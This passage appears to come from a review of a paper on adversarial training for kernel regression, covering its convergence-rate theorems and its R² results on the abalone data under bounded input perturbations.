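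The paper also proves faster rates, such as σ²p/n for a linear kernel, but only when δ is below a level that depends on σ/R, so the user can no longer be sure of choosing a suitable radius without knowing the noise. None of these theorems gives a rate comparable to the sparse rate s log p / n. The paper uses an ℓ2 attack in feature space, and the resulting penalty does not set individual coefficients to zero.

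On the abalone data, adversarial training with a radius proportional to 1/√n gave an R² of 0.57 on clean test inputs, the same as cross-validated kernel ridge regression. When an attacker could move every input coordinate by up to 0.1, R² fell to 0.13 for adversarial training and −0.16 for kernel ridge regression. Adversarial training with a fixed feature radius of 0.1 raised R² under this attack to 0.30 but lowered R² on clean inputs to 0.38.
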